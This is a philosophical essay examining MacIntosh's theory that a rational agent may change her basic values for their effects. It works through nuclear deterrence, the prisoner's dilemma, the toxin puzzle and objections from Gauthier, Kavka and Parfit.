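On the traditional view, as MacIntosh describes it, there are three kinds of reason to want something. It may be objectively good, have a feature one already values, or lead to something one already values. None of these gives the defender a reason to want retaliation. MacIntosh adds a fourth kind, which is that wanting the thing would lead to something one already values. The defender has this reason, because wanting retaliation makes peace more likely.

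In MacIntosh's 2013 paper, the same thing happens when children learn to be moral. Young children want treats and approval, and they can't hide much from their parents, who won't trust them with treats until they see that the children really care about being fair. So the children have a selfish reason to start caring about fairness for its own sake, and they don't stop once they have the treats. MacIntosh offers this as a parable, without psychological evidence, but it makes it seem much less strange that a value could outlast its original purpose.

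By her old values, the defender also does best to acquire a wish to retaliate that would last even if deterrence failed. If she wanted to retaliate only as a means of deterrence, an enemy who could read her values would see that the wish would lapse as soon as he attacked, so it wouldn't deter him.

### The second mover's new values

The simplest change the second mover could make is to reverse her ranking of her top two outcomes when she meets someone who cooperates because of her values. Mutual cooperation with him is then worth 4 to her and exploiting him is worth 3. By her old values, making this change gets her 3 instead of 2. Once he has cooperated, cooperating too is better by her new values.

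This is enough if she can see her partner's move before she chooses. MacIntosh wants a solution that also works when neither player can see what the other does, and then it isn't enough for both to rank mutual cooperation first. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, shows why with another set of figures. Suppose each player values mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the options look like this:

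- Cooperate: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25
- Defect: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25

Both players would love to cooperate, but neither has a reason to go ahead. Each needs to want to do her own part, as well as wanting the result. MacIntosh therefore proposes a longer ranking, from most to least preferred:

1. Defecting against anyone who she knows has defected or probably will, and against people who always cooperate or always defect.
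2. Both players cooperating.
3. Cooperating with people who choose as if the first two items were also at the top of their rankings, unless she knows that they have defected or probably will.
4. Exploiting such people.
5. Cooperating with someone who defects.

When two people with this ranking meet, neither is the kind of person the other most wants to defect against. Each can achieve the third item by cooperating but only the fourth by defecting, so each has sufficient reason to cooperate. Each knows the other has this reason too, so each can also expect to achieve the second item.

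The third item describes the partner by his first two values to avoid circularity. If each player wanted to cooperate only with people who wanted to cooperate with her, each player's wish would depend on the other's, and nothing would start them cooperating.

A player also doesn't have to wait for anyone else to change first. Judged by her old values, after adopting the new ranking she still gets 2 against people who always defect, 4 against people who always cooperate, and 2 against someone with ordinary values. With someone who shares the new ranking, she gets 3 instead of 2. So changing leaves her no worse off in any of these cases, whereas the defender must accept a small risk of the worst outcome.

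MacIntosh regards the result as a defence of morality. A person who has changed in this way cooperates because she wants to do the right thing, whereas the people in Thomas Hobbes's theory cooperate only because they fear a penalty. She treats people like herself this way, but the first item on her list includes exploiting anyone who always cooperates, which most people would not call moral.

### Why the values last into the endgame

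The next table gives the choices at each stage for an agent whose values change. The second mover's figures come from reversing her top two outcomes.

| Choice | Values she has at the time | Her options |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, before the enemy decides | Old | Change her values: −10. Keep them: −90. |
| Defender, after a deterrable attacker attacks | New | Retaliate: −100. Revert and hold back: −200. |
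| Second mover, before her partner moves | Old | Change her values: 3. Keep them: 2. |
| Second mover, after he cooperates | New | Cooperate: 4. Revert and defect: 3. |

After the others have acted, she can ask again whether her present values are the best ones to have. Gauthier's first theory failed on this question. But she now answers it by her new values, and going back to the old ones would stop her from doing what she most wants to do. MacIntosh says that she can always reconsider her values and commitments, but that their having already influenced others is no reason to do so. She would go back only if she discovered that she had committed herself on a false assumption, or if a further change would serve her new values.

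This also distinguishes her from someone who has locked in her behaviour. A defender with new values wants the retaliation to happen, so she would refuse a chance to stop it, unlike the defender who merely armed a machine. MacIntosh calls the second mover with new values a "happy and willing Co-operator", whereas someone with an irrevocable disposition cooperates only because she can't get rid of it.

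Suppose the only lock available were a pill that changed the defender's values. MacIntosh argues that anyone who thinks it rational to arm the machine should think it rational to take the pill. Her actions afterwards would also be her own, done because she wanted to do them. He adds, more controversially, that a fully rational person wouldn't need the pill, because her values would change once she saw the advantage of changing them.

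Working backward from the last move now also gives a different result. The partner reasons that if he cooperates, the second mover will cooperate, because that is what she most wants. He expects 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so he cooperates. MacIntosh can therefore accept that rational agents maximize at every point, which Gauthier and McClennen must deny.

By the time the players choose whether to cooperate, their values have changed and they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. One might object that they have escaped the dilemma instead of solving it. But MacIntosh treats the encounter as having two steps, in which the players first choose their values and then choose their acts. They begin with ordinary values, which give them reason to take the first step. He has to defend the claim that a rational agent can choose values for this reason.

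### An illustration with two rounds

The idea can also apply to people who meet more than once. The following example illustrates MacIntosh's theory but is not his own. Two people play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and both know there will be only two. They choose at the same time in each round, and they can read each other's values before they start.

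Suppose first that both have ordinary values. In the second round they have no future dealings to protect, so both defect, whatever happened in the first. Cooperating in the first round can't earn anyone better treatment in the second, so both defect in the first round too. Each ends with 2 + 2 = 4. The same reasoning works for any known number of rounds, because it starts from defection in the last round and moves back one round at a time.

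Now suppose that both have MacIntosh's longer ranking. Even in the last round, each would rather cooperate with a partner like herself than exploit her, so the argument has no last-round defection to start from. Both cooperate in the second round and, for the same reason, in the first. Each ends with 3 + 3 = 6 by her old values.

By those old values, a player would do even better to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7. But she would have to return to her old values between the rounds, and by her new ones she has no reason to. If the other player could foresee that she would, he would have no reason to trust her.

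Both players' values have to change for this to work. If only one player changes her values, the other will still defect in the last round. She can tell this from his values, so she defects against him throughout and each gets 4. They also need to judge each other's values correctly. If he only seems to share her values, she will cooperate and he can exploit her.

### What each theory evaluates first

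MacIntosh explains the difference between his theory and its rivals by the order in which they evaluate things.

| Theory | What the agent evaluates first | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Received theory | Acts, by whether they maximize | An intention is rational if it is an intention to do a rational act. |
| Gauthier's first theory | Intentions, by whether forming them maximizes | An act is rational if it carries out a rational intention. |
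| Gauthier's second theory | An intention together with its act, by whether both would leave her better off than never having had the intention | The act is rational if this is still true when the time comes. |
| MacIntosh's theory | Values, by whether replacing them would serve them better | An act is rational if it maximizes by the values she then has, and an intention is rational if it is an intention to do such an act. |

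Gauthier evaluated intentions at an earlier time so that their effects on other people would count, but he kept the agent's values fixed. On MacIntosh's theory, her values change when keeping the old ones would lose her those people's cooperation or restraint.

The defender's expected result is −10 under his theory, the same as under Gauthier's first theory or with a reliable retaliation machine. His theory improves on Gauthier's because she has no reason to revert, and on the machine because she can carry out the threat by choice. Retaliating is still the worst outcome by her old values, but if she ever has to retaliate, she no longer judges the outcome by them.

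The theory also allows the threats that Gauthier gave up. Acquiring the new values only has to be a good bet by the old ones, so it doesn't matter that carrying out a threat leaves the agent worse off by the old values than if she had never made it. Similarly, if a partner becomes 80 percent likely to cooperate when the agent is certain to cooperate after him, she should come to want to cooperate with him even if he turns out to have defected.

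The longer ranking from 1991 wouldn't help her here. Its first item is defecting against anyone she knows has defected, and a partner who insisted on guaranteed cooperation would see this and refuse to deal with her. She needs different values for this partner from the ones that serve her best with people like herself. So on MacIntosh's theory, the values a rational agent should adopt depend on whom she has to influence and what they require of her, and there is no single set she should adopt and keep for life.

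## When going back is justified

On MacIntosh's theory, the defender picks new values to suit the enemy she hopes to influence. MacIntosh lets her go back on her commitment in two cases. One is that she discovers it rested on a false assumption, such as a mistaken belief about the enemy. The other is that a further change of values would best serve the values she has now.

Under her new values, the commitment's past influence on an attacker is part of her reason to retaliate against him, so it is not a third ground for going back. She may let him off if the commitment could never have influenced him.

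### A lost bet and a bet that was never on offer

Suppose that the enemy attacks, and the defender then learns that a timer nobody could stop had launched the missiles, so nothing she wanted or intended could have prevented the attack. MacIntosh agrees that retaliating would be pointless. He concludes that she should have come to want retaliation only against attackers whom her readiness to retaliate could have deterred.

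The case is different when an attacker who can be deterred attacks anyway. The defender knew he would still attack one time in twenty. She made a good bet and lost, whereas with the timer there was nothing to bet on. Similarly, a bookmaker keeps the stake when a horse loses but usually returns it if the horse never ran.

People often say that deterrence has failed in both cases, and Kroon reports an argument against nuclear deterrence that relies on this description. MacIntosh instead uses "deter" to mean lowering the chance that someone will attack. In this sense, a threat that cut the chance from 90 percent to 5 deterred him even if he then attacked.

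This explains how someone who already wants to punish deterrable attackers can tell whether she is facing one, but it still doesn't give retaliation a useful purpose.

In his second theory, Gauthier treats a lost bet as a discovery that the threat was not the defender's best course. But this seems to confuse believing that a threat is the best bet with believing that it will turn out well. The defender believed that threatening was the best bet, and the attack gives her no reason to doubt that. If she expected the threat to fail, she can't also have believed that it would turn out well. A homeowner who buys insurance and never has a fire would have been richer without it, but she hasn't discovered that buying it was a mistake. Gauthier can still say that the defender has learned something important, which is that the threat made her life go worse. The dispute is then whether that gives her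 a reason to drop the threat.

Gauthier's first theory has the opposite difficulty. When the defender made the threat, she reasonably believed that she could deter this enemy, so the theory seems to require her to retaliate even after she learns about the timer. MacIntosh suggests that Gauthier could either limit the disposition to attackers whom the defender still believes she could have deterred, or judge dispositions by the facts instead of by her beliefs.

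The condition also applies to assurances. Suppose the farmer learns after her harvest that her neighbour helps everyone, whatever they promise him, so her assurance could not have made a difference. Her new values, as MacIntosh describes them, require her to keep commitments only with people who are open to influence, so she may stay at home. Gauthier's second theory also allows this, because without the promise she would have had the same help and owed nothing. Most people would think she owes a generous neighbour at least as much as a calculating one. Neither theory can support that view if she cares only about her own harvest.

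### Why the duty lapses

The defender has changed her whole ranking of outcomes, so it isn't obvious how a fact about one enemy could release her. MacIntosh gives two possible explanations. The first, from Hume, is that a desire that rests on a belief disappears, and rationally should, when the belief turns out to be false, as someone may stop wanting a painting after learning it is a forgery. The second is that the defender keeps her desire but it doesn't apply to this enemy. She still wants to retaliate against attackers she made less likely to attack, and he isn't one of them.

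The explanation in which she keeps the desire fits better with his claim that she wants retaliation for its own sake. If she lost the desire when she lost the belief behind it, he would have to explain why she doesn't lose it as soon as the threat fails to prevent an attack. He could answer that the desire rested only on the belief that the threat would make an attack less likely. But he wouldn't need this answer if she only ever wanted to retaliate against attackers who could be deterred.

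The two explanations can also lead to different acts. Suppose the enemy forged the timer's records, and the defender finds out a week later. If her desire disappeared when she read them, she went back to hating all harm, and with the attack over she has no reason to regain it. If she kept the desire, she now retaliates. An enemy who could read her values would therefore gain more from a forgery if Hume's account were true of her.

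MacIntosh is also unclear about how much influence is enough. He says in one place that her values cover agents who are "in some degree" open to influence. But he also says that a machine that retaliates automatically should spare an attacker if it could never have lowered his odds of attacking enough to make arming it worthwhile. If a threat lowered an enemy's chance of attacking only from 90 percent to 80, then by her old values threatening him was worth 0.8 × (−200) = −160, compared with −90 for making no threat. He was open to influence in some degree, but she would never have threatened him if she had known how little. The stricter wording suits MacIntosh's theory better, since her old values gave her no reason to want retaliation against such an enemy.

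### How sure she has to be

The timer is an easy case because the defender knows the truth. Usually she would have to guess, and the attack itself is evidence. The figures below, which are not MacIntosh's, test his condition.

Suppose that 10 percent of enemies are undeterrable and always attack. The rest attack 90 percent of the time if she makes no threat and 5 percent of the time if she makes one. If she threatens 100 enemies, all 10 undeterrable ones attack, and so do 4.5 of the other 90 on average. The chance that an enemy who attacks after her threat was undeterrable is therefore 10 ÷ 14.5, or about 69 percent.

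MacIntosh's wording doesn't settle whether a defender should retaliate if she thinks her attacker probably wasn't deterrable. His 2013 paper describes a defender who refrains only if she "learns" that her threat could never have worked. This defender hasn't learned that, so by that wording she should retaliate. His 1992 paper describes retaliating against attackers "still believed to have been deterrable". She thinks hers probably wasn't, so by that wording she should hold back.

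Her old values give a way to choose between these standards, because they favour whichever one leads to less harm overall:

- No threat: 0.91 × (−100) = −91
- A threat that she carries out against every attacker: 0.145 × (−200) = −29
- A threat that she carries out only against deterrable attackers, if she could always recognize them: 0.10 × (−100) + 0.045 × (−200) = −19

Ideally, she would spare the undeterrable attackers and no others. But suppose she can't tell them apart and spares anyone who was more likely than not undeterrable. Every attacker has the same 69 percent chance of having been undeterrable, so she spares them all. Deterrable enemies can work this out in advance, so she fails to deter them.

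The unravelling isn't quite complete, however. If deterrable enemies went back to attacking 90 percent of the time, an attacker would be only 11 percent likely to be undeterrable, and she would have reason to retaliate again. If their attacks become gradually more common as retaliation becomes less likely, the only stable result is that they attack about one time in nine. At that rate half of all attackers are deterrable, and she could either retaliate or not. A cut-off of 50 percent therefore more than doubles attacks by deterrable enemies. With a cut-off of 10 percent she would never retaliate, and her threat would be worthless.

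Her new values determine where the cut-off lies. With the figures given earlier, sparing a deterrable attacker is as serious a mistake for her as retaliating against an undeterrable one, so the cut-off is 50 percent. After an attack, retaliating is worth about −169 to her and holding back about −131, so she holds back. She would deter more enemies if she minded more about sparing a deterrable attacker. If she valued that outcome at −400 instead of −200, holding back would be worth about −193 and she would retaliate. So when many enemies are undeterrable, by her old values, she would do better to have a stronger wish to retaliate. About two in three of the attackers she then punished would be undeterrable.

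*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a similar problem in cyberwarfare, where a defender wants to punish only the guilty attacker but has unreliable evidence of who it was. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they become more aggressive too. Enemies who can't be deterred would create much the same problem for a defender who doesn't punish when in doubt, because their presence would make it harder to tell when a deterrable attacker was guilty.

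She can avoid much of this if she has evidence besides the attack, such as records of when someone set the timer. Suppose her investigators correctly clear 95 percent of undeterrable attackers and wrongly clear 1 percent of deterrable ones. If she spares only those they clear, deterrable enemies have almost as much to fear as before, and her expected result improves from −29 to about −19.5. An attacker they don't clear is about 90 percent likely to have been deterrable. MacIntosh's two wordings then lead to nearly the same choices.

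Enemies might still try to qualify for the exemption. MacIntosh rules this out by stipulating that the enemy has no control over whether he is locked in or sensitive to threats. A real enemy might be able to make his attack irrevocable, prove it, and escape retaliation because threats could no longer influence him. To prevent this, the defender would also have to want to retaliate against anyone she could have deterred from locking himself in.

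### Whether someone could buy off the commitment

MacIntosh's other condition allows a further change of values when the new values call for it. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, he imagines a paternalist who worries about the defender's character. After the attack, the paternalist won't let her retaliate, but will retaliate for her if she comes to prefer that there be no further harm. By her present values, retaliation by someone else is better than none, so she should become a pacifist to bring it about.

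Once she has changed, she will be horrified by what the paternalist is about to do, so the arrangement works only if she can no longer stop it. But the enemy gains nothing from her conversion, since he suffers the same retaliation either way. If he had foreseen the whole episode, he would have been just as afraid to attack. The paternalist's case is therefore very different from ordinary reversion, in which the attacker escapes retaliation.

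A less high-minded third party might pay her to let the attacker go. MacIntosh says that only the need to secure retaliation could make it rational for her to stop wanting it. That follows if she prefers retaliation after an attack to everything else, as he says elsewhere in the paper, but not if her preference has a limited strength, as it does in the figures used here.

The second mover shows the problem on a smaller scale. After her values change, cooperating with her partner is worth 4 to her and exploiting him is worth 3. Suppose he has cooperated, and a stranger offers her something worth 2 if she defects. Defecting is now worth 5 to her, so she takes the offer. She doesn't need to change her values again, because defecting is the best option by the values she already has.

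A partner who foresees such an offer has to estimate how likely it is. As with any other doubt about her reliability, he should cooperate only if he thinks the chance is below one half. If he thinks it is higher, she needs to want to return his cooperation so much that nobody is likely to offer enough to dissuade her. That stronger wish is worth having by her old values, because it secures his cooperation.

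An attacker could make this kind of offer himself by holding some missiles in reserve and saying that he will use them if the defender retaliates. If a second attack would cost her another 150, retaliating would be worth −250 to her and holding back −200, so she would hold back. An attacker who could plan this far ahead would have little to fear from her original threat.

If she preferred retaliation to everything else, his reserve would make no difference. But she would then retaliate even if it meant the end of the human race, which is far more than her purpose requires. MacIntosh's own rule that the change in her preferences should be minimal suggests that her wish to retaliate should be just strong enough to withstand the offers and threats that her enemies can actually make.

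Even an unlimited wish to retaliate could leave room for a bargain. Suppose a powerful ally promises to punish the next two deterrable attackers if she gives up wanting to punish this one. If she wants deterrable attackers in general to suffer retaliation, she should agree, because two would be punished instead of one. If she specifically wants to retaliate against this attacker, she should refuse. The present attacker would gladly arrange such an offer to escape retaliation, so the more specific wish is better by her old values. People often think of promises the same way. Someone who has given her word wants to keep it, and wouldn't usually break it to get two strangers to keep theirs.

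### Gauthier on changing one's mind

Gauthier lists three cases where an agent may reasonably change her mind about an assurance. She may find that she misunderstood her situation when she gave it. The situation when she has to keep it may differ significantly from what she reasonably expected. Or her values and priorities may have changed. He says only that his account offers a natural way to assess such cases.

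Unexpected circumstances justify going back on an agreement only if keeping it would leave a person worse off than if she had never made it. Suppose a farmer agrees to exchange help with her neighbour, then hurts her back after he has helped her. If helping him would now leave her with a payoff of 2.5 instead of 3, she should still do it, because she would have had 2 without the bargain. If it would leave her with 1, she may stay at home. This seems close to what people ordinarily expect of one another, though a neighbour who knows about her bad back may want better terms.

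An unexpected side effect of the promise is a harder case for the test. Imagine that another neighbour takes offence at the bargain and stops lending the farmer his plough, which lowers her payoff by 1.5. If she helps with the second harvest, she now ends with 1.5, less than the 2 she would have had with no bargain, so under the test she may break her promise. But she has lost the plough whether she helps or not, and the neighbour who helped her did everything she hoped for. It is hard to see why he should go without help because someone else took offence. Gauthier acknowledges this kind of case and thinks he can deal with it by having agents judge whole policies instead of single commitments.

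He illustrates policies with a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. A particular price war may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the benefit to its reputation. The firm should still retaliate if the policy leaves it better off overall than having no such policy. Going back is then justified only when the loss from carrying out one threat would exceed everything the policy has gained or can be expected to gain. Going back on a nuclear threat is justified by this test, since no series of earlier successes could make up for carrying it out. For smaller threats, though, the policy is open to the objection in Parfit's coconut case.

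Changed priorities are the hardest item on the list. If the farmer could escape her promise just by ceasing to care about it, her neighbour would be foolish to rely on it. Gauthier presumably doesn't mean to include a change that happens only because she has already received the help. But people's values also change for reasons unrelated to the bargain, as when someone has a child or loses her faith.

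These changes are a problem for MacIntosh too. His second mover has no reason to give up her new values once her partner has cooperated, but she might lose them by accident. If she woke up the next morning with her old values, defecting would serve them best. The old values would also pass his test, because once her partner has moved, no other set would serve them better. She would have done nothing irrational at any stage, and her partner would still end up with 1. Her partner therefore has to judge how long her values will last as well as what they are.

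Altner, building on Gauthier's work, suggests that an earlier self may sometimes have rational authority over the self who acts. One could use this to argue that the second mover is still bound by the values she had when she committed. But Altner is concerned with choices that the agent's reasons leave open, and the second mover's present reasons clearly favour defecting.

### Who keeps the commitment and who goes back

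The table below compares the theories in five cases, assuming the standard payoffs and no side offers. "Go back" means that the agent should not carry out the commitment when the time comes. In many of these cases she could have foreseen this, so she could not have made the commitment sincerely.

The first row is the view that she should maximize by her original values. Lewis takes this view of retaliation.

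The row for Gauthier's first theory shows the results he intended. If Vorobej and MacIntosh are right about reversion, its entries should all match those in the first row. The row for his second theory is based on each commitment taken separately, and a wider policy could change some of its entries. Bratman's regret test favours going back in every case, although Mintoff (1996) extends Bratman's theory of intention to argue that acting on a rational intention can be rational. An updateless agent can spare undeterrable attackers by making an exception for them in her policy, if she can recognize them by something other than the attack.

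| Theory | The partner has cooperated | The toxin money is in the bank | The partner who was 80 percent likely to cooperate has defected | A deterrable attacker has attacked | She learns that the attacker was never deterrable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing by unchanged values | Go back | Go back | Go back | Go back | Go back |
| Gauthier's first theory | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, unless the disposition exempts him |
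| Gauthier's second theory | Keep | Keep | Go back | Go back | Go back |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Keep | Keep | Go back | Go back | Go back |
| Bratman's regret test | Go back | Go back | Go back | Go back | Go back |
| Updateless decision theory | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Go back, if her policy makes the exception |
| MacIntosh's theory | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Go back |

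## Whether it is rational and possible to change one's values for their effect

On MacIntosh's theory, an agent can carry out a threat or keep an assurance without acting against her values, because her values changed before she made it. The theory works only if it can be rational to start wanting something because wanting it is useful. Kavka, an early critic, considered and rejected this idea in his paper on deterrence, and later refereed one of MacIntosh's papers defending it.

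### A wish at odds with everything else

MacIntosh has the defender change her whole ranking because, as Kavka and Lewis objected, her other values could outweigh an added wish to retaliate. Kavka had considered a complete change too. As MacIntosh reports, he thought the defender could corrupt herself in three ways:

- She could become disposed to act against her own values.
- She could acquire a wish to retaliate that conflicts with most of what she values, and become disposed to act on it.
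- She could change her values or beliefs so thoroughly that retaliating would serve them best.

MacIntosh agrees that it is irrational to act against one's values, or on a wish that most of them oppose. He also agrees that a person would corrupt herself by changing her beliefs for the benefits of doing so, since beliefs should follow evidence. But he sees nothing irrational in a person who has accurate beliefs and consistent values and acts on them. Kavka can call someone who has changed her values corrupt only by the standard of her old values, which gave her reason to make the change.

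This is a good answer to the charge that she is irrational, but Kavka also meant that she would become a worse person. MacIntosh replies that condemning her for this would be unfair. People would have called her a monster if she had done nothing to prevent the destruction of half the planet, so they can't also call her one for doing what was needed to prevent it. A critic could answer that refusing to become a killer isn't the same as doing nothing.

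The defender may also seem to have turned herself into a doomsday machine. MacIntosh replies that she acquired her new values knowingly and would retaliate because that would be what she most wanted to do.

But acting on one's strongest wish may not be enough. If an enemy secretly rewired her brain so that she loved violence, she would still be acting on her strongest wish. MacIntosh discusses a similar case in reply to the objection that people are their present values, so that anyone who changed her values would cease to exist. He imagines Christ acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove, the crazed nuclear strategist of Stanley Kubrick's film. If someone wipes Christ's brain and installs Strangelove's psychology against his will, Christ no longer exists. But if Christ acquires violent values because he sees that this is the best way to protect people, he is still Christ, because his later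 values grew rationally out of his earlier ones, much as beliefs change with new evidence.

This explains how the defender could survive the change and how her later actions could be her own. But the explanation assumes that the change is rational, so it can't support that claim.

### Satisfying a desire by losing it

In the Gift Dilemma, someone offers to give you something you badly want, but only if you come to badly want not to have it. If you agree, you will own the thing and wish you didn't. It seems odd to say this would satisfy your desire, since you will no longer have the desire when the gift arrives.

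MacIntosh answers by distinguishing satisfaction from utility, which he uses here in a narrower sense than usual. You get satisfaction if what you wanted comes about, but you get utility only if it comes about while you still want it. If you accept the gift, you get satisfaction without utility. He thinks rational agents aim at satisfaction, so he concludes that you should accept.

The life insurance example supports this. If a rational desire always included a desire to keep it until it was fulfilled, then, as MacIntosh points out, a woman who insured her life for her children would want them to have the money when she was dead, and would also want to be alive then, still wanting it. Buying the insurance would be irrational, which is absurd.

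But this doesn't show that you should accept the gift, because you may want to enjoy it as well as own it. MacIntosh agrees that in that case you should refuse. Most people want to enjoy gifts as well as own them, so few would face the dilemma.

You can also foresee that you will hate owning the thing, and it seems imprudent to ignore this. MacIntosh thinks you may ignore it unless you now care about what you will want later. His example is a person who wants to spend all his money on movies but expects to wish, at fifty, that he had bought a house. If this person treated his future wants as present ones, he would rank the movies above the house and the house above the movies, and he couldn't act on such a ranking. MacIntosh seems to overlook that the person could give his future wants some weight and save part of his money, just as he might take a friend's wishes into account, without ranking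 anything inconsistently.

This dispute doesn't affect the cases of the defender and the second mover, since both will still want what they changed their values to get. One could therefore reject MacIntosh's advice about the gift but accept his advice to them.

### Wanting something because it pays

The charge of bad faith is harder to answer. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. The reward would be no evidence that the belief was true. Like someone who adopts this belief for the reward, the defender seems to have come to favour retaliation because favouring it is advantageous.

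MacIntosh thinks changing one's basic values is unlike changing one's beliefs, because beliefs have to fit the evidence and basic values don't. The defender knows throughout how many people retaliation would kill, and only her attitude toward killing them changes. If there are no facts about what people ought to want for its own sake, she can change that attitude without ignoring any facts.

Kavka objected to this in his referee's report. He asked why a person should care whether any of her values is satisfied if the only justification for each is that it serves an earlier one. MacIntosh answers that a basic value doesn't need a justification. One person may be born wanting to eat chocolate and another wanting to eat anything else. Each can reasonably keep that desire unless a different one would do more to bring about what he wants. And someone who wants a thing for its own sake already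 cares whether it happens.

That seems right, but it leaves a gap that MacIntosh credits Howard Sobel with pointing out. A good argument that an act would be useful makes a rational person want to do it. So a good argument that wanting retaliation would be useful should make her want to have that desire, but it isn't obvious how she gets from there to wanting retaliation. MacIntosh replies that in these unusual situations, a reason to want the desire is also a reason to have it, which comes close to restating his theory. Many philosophers would say that a desire's usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for having it, because it has nothing to do with the thing desired.

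The case against changing one's values for their effect is stronger if some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. Millions of deaths would then be just as bad after an attack as before it, and someone who came to favour them would be making a mistake. In 1992 MacIntosh suggested that if it is objectively better to want to retaliate, then retaliating must also be objectively better, all things considered. He compared the badness of the deaths to evidence against a claim when there is stronger evidence for it. This is difficult to accept, because the benefit of deterrence comes from wanting to retaliate, and the retaliation itself adds nothing to it.

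By 2013, MacIntosh had a better answer. He argued that even if what is good never changes, a rational person doesn't always have to aim at it. The deaths are still bad, but that no longer gives the defender a reason to hold back. Someone who believes in objective value will ask why not. MacIntosh replies that theories requiring rational people always to have the same aim contradict themselves.

### The contradiction argument

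The argument applies to any permanent aim, including bringing about what is objectively good or obeying moral laws that everyone could follow. With reducing harm as the aim, it goes like this:

1. A rational agent always aims to reduce harm.
2. She should therefore do whatever she can expect to reduce harm most.
3. It is irrational for her to intend to cause pointless harm, even if she intends to do so only in some unlikely event.
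4. In some possible situation, the act that would reduce harm most would also give her such an intention. For example, she might prevent an attack by visiting a hypnotist who would make her intend to retaliate.
5. So she should visit the hypnotist.
6. If an intention is irrational, it is also irrational to do something that would produce it.
7. So she should not visit the hypnotist.
8. The theory thus implies that she both should and should not visit the hypnotist. No true theory implies a contradiction, so the theory is false.

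MacIntosh relies on the sixth premise, though he doesn't list it separately, when he says that rules about intentions "imply restrictions on permitted actions". He concludes that a rational agent's aim must change in such a situation. Once she no longer aims to reduce harm in every case, the intention to retaliate isn't irrational for her, and she has no reason to avoid acquiring it.

The argument doesn't depend on whether hypnotists exist. MacIntosh argues that a theory is false if it implies a contradiction about any possible act, even one nobody can ever do.

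He also uses the argument against Gauthier's second theory, which rules out threats because carrying one out leaves the agent worse off than if she had never made it. Suppose the defender can have someone brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. By her present values, this would make her much better off, so on Gauthier's theory she should arrange it. But the theory also rules out the intention she would end up with, so it seems that she shouldn't arrange it.

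The brainwashing example doesn't quite work. MacIntosh says the brainwashing would give the agent values that made the threat rational even by Gauthier's standard, which measures how well her life goes by whatever values she has. Gauthier then has no reason to condemn her new intention or to tell her not to acquire it. To find a contradiction, MacIntosh needs a case in which the agent acquires the intention while her values stay the same, or a theory whose standard doesn't depend on her values.

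A theory of objective value has such a standard. If pointless harm is always bad, intending to cause it is still a mistake after the brainwashing. The argument depends on its sixth premise to succeed against these theories.

Anyone who accepts Parfit's idea of rational irrationality will reject that premise. Parfit considers a person who believes she should always do what is best for herself. She could acquire a disposition that would benefit her on the whole but make her do some things that are bad for her. She can't avoid irrationality altogether, because if she acquires the disposition, she will later act irrationally, and if she doesn't, she has already failed to do what is best for her. By her own theory, she should still acquire it, because that is the better course. Parfit wrote this in reply to Gauthier, but it works just as well against MacIntosh.

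On this view, the defender should visit the hypnotist even though the visit will give her an irrational intention. This is consistent, just as a doctor can consistently recommend a vaccine that causes a fever without thinking that fevers are healthy.

MacIntosh discusses a reply that sounds similar, that the theories he criticizes may consist of instructions rather than statements. Instructions can conflict without contradicting each other, and many philosophers accept that some conflicts between moral duties can't be resolved. He answers that an agent with conflicting instructions still doesn't know what to do. He adds that people usually put these theories forward as truths about what is rational, so the conflict is a contradiction.

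Both answers are reasonable if the theory forbids the visit to the hypnotist. But under the theory, Parfit's defender should go. If the attack comes, she should drop the intention if she can. She won't be rational at every moment, but the theory never gives her conflicting instructions about the same choice.

MacIntosh might insist that a rational agent has a duty never to have such an intention, and that this includes never acquiring one. Even then, she gets a single answer about whether to go to the hypnotist, and it depends on how strict the duty is. If other considerations can outweigh it, preventing a nuclear attack surely does, and she should go. If nothing can outweigh it, she should stay away, and the instruction to reduce harm has an exception.

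MacIntosh tries to rule out an exception of this kind. He imagines someone whose aim is to reduce harm, but never by means of an intention to cause it. An evil demon will make her violate this aim at once unless she does something that will give her a conditional intention to violate it later. MacIntosh says she must surely try to comply with her aim as often as possible, so she both must and must not do it. But people who believe in absolute prohibitions often deny that they should keep violations to a minimum. Someone who thinks murder is always wrong needn't think that he should commit one murder now to stop himself from committing two later.

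The sixth premise would also cause trouble for MacIntosh's own theory. He holds that it is irrational to intend an act that won't best serve the values one will have when acting. Suppose the billionaire in the toxin puzzle pays only for an intention that is irrational in this sense, and offers you a pill that will produce one. Taking the pill would serve your values very well, so you should take it. But it would give you an irrational intention, so by the sixth premise you shouldn't. You can't avoid this conflict by coming to want the toxin, because your intention would then be rational and the billionaire wouldn't pay. MacIntosh could say that it is rational to take the pill even though the intention is irrational, but then his opponents can say the same about the defender and the hypnotist.

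The argument shows that anyone who holds a theory with a fixed aim must accept that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational, but it doesn't refute every such theory. Parfit is happy to accept this implication. Gauthier would be less happy to, because he thought it counted against a theory if being rational could be a curse.

### Whether values can change on demand

Even if the defender should change her values, she may be unable to. MacIntosh claims that a fully rational person wouldn't need a pill to change hers, and he supports this with two comparisons. When such a person sees that it is raining, she automatically believes it and stops believing that she won't need an umbrella. When she sees that an act would get her what she wants, she starts wanting to do it. He thinks her basic values would change just as directly.

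He asks us to imagine people whose values always change in this way, and who always do what serves the values they have at the time. They can make effective threats and assurances, and they may pity the rest of us, who can't. He sees nothing irrational about them, and thinks it would be irrational for them to give up this ability.

But the comparisons don't quite fit. Rain changes people's beliefs because it is evidence. If someone offered you money to believe it was raining, you would probably go on believing whatever you believed before, and the billionaire's offer looks more like this bribe. Wanting to do something because it is useful is a closer match, but that wish normally disappears when the act stops being useful. The defender's wish has to arise because it is useful and then persist when it is useless, and neither comparison is an example of this.

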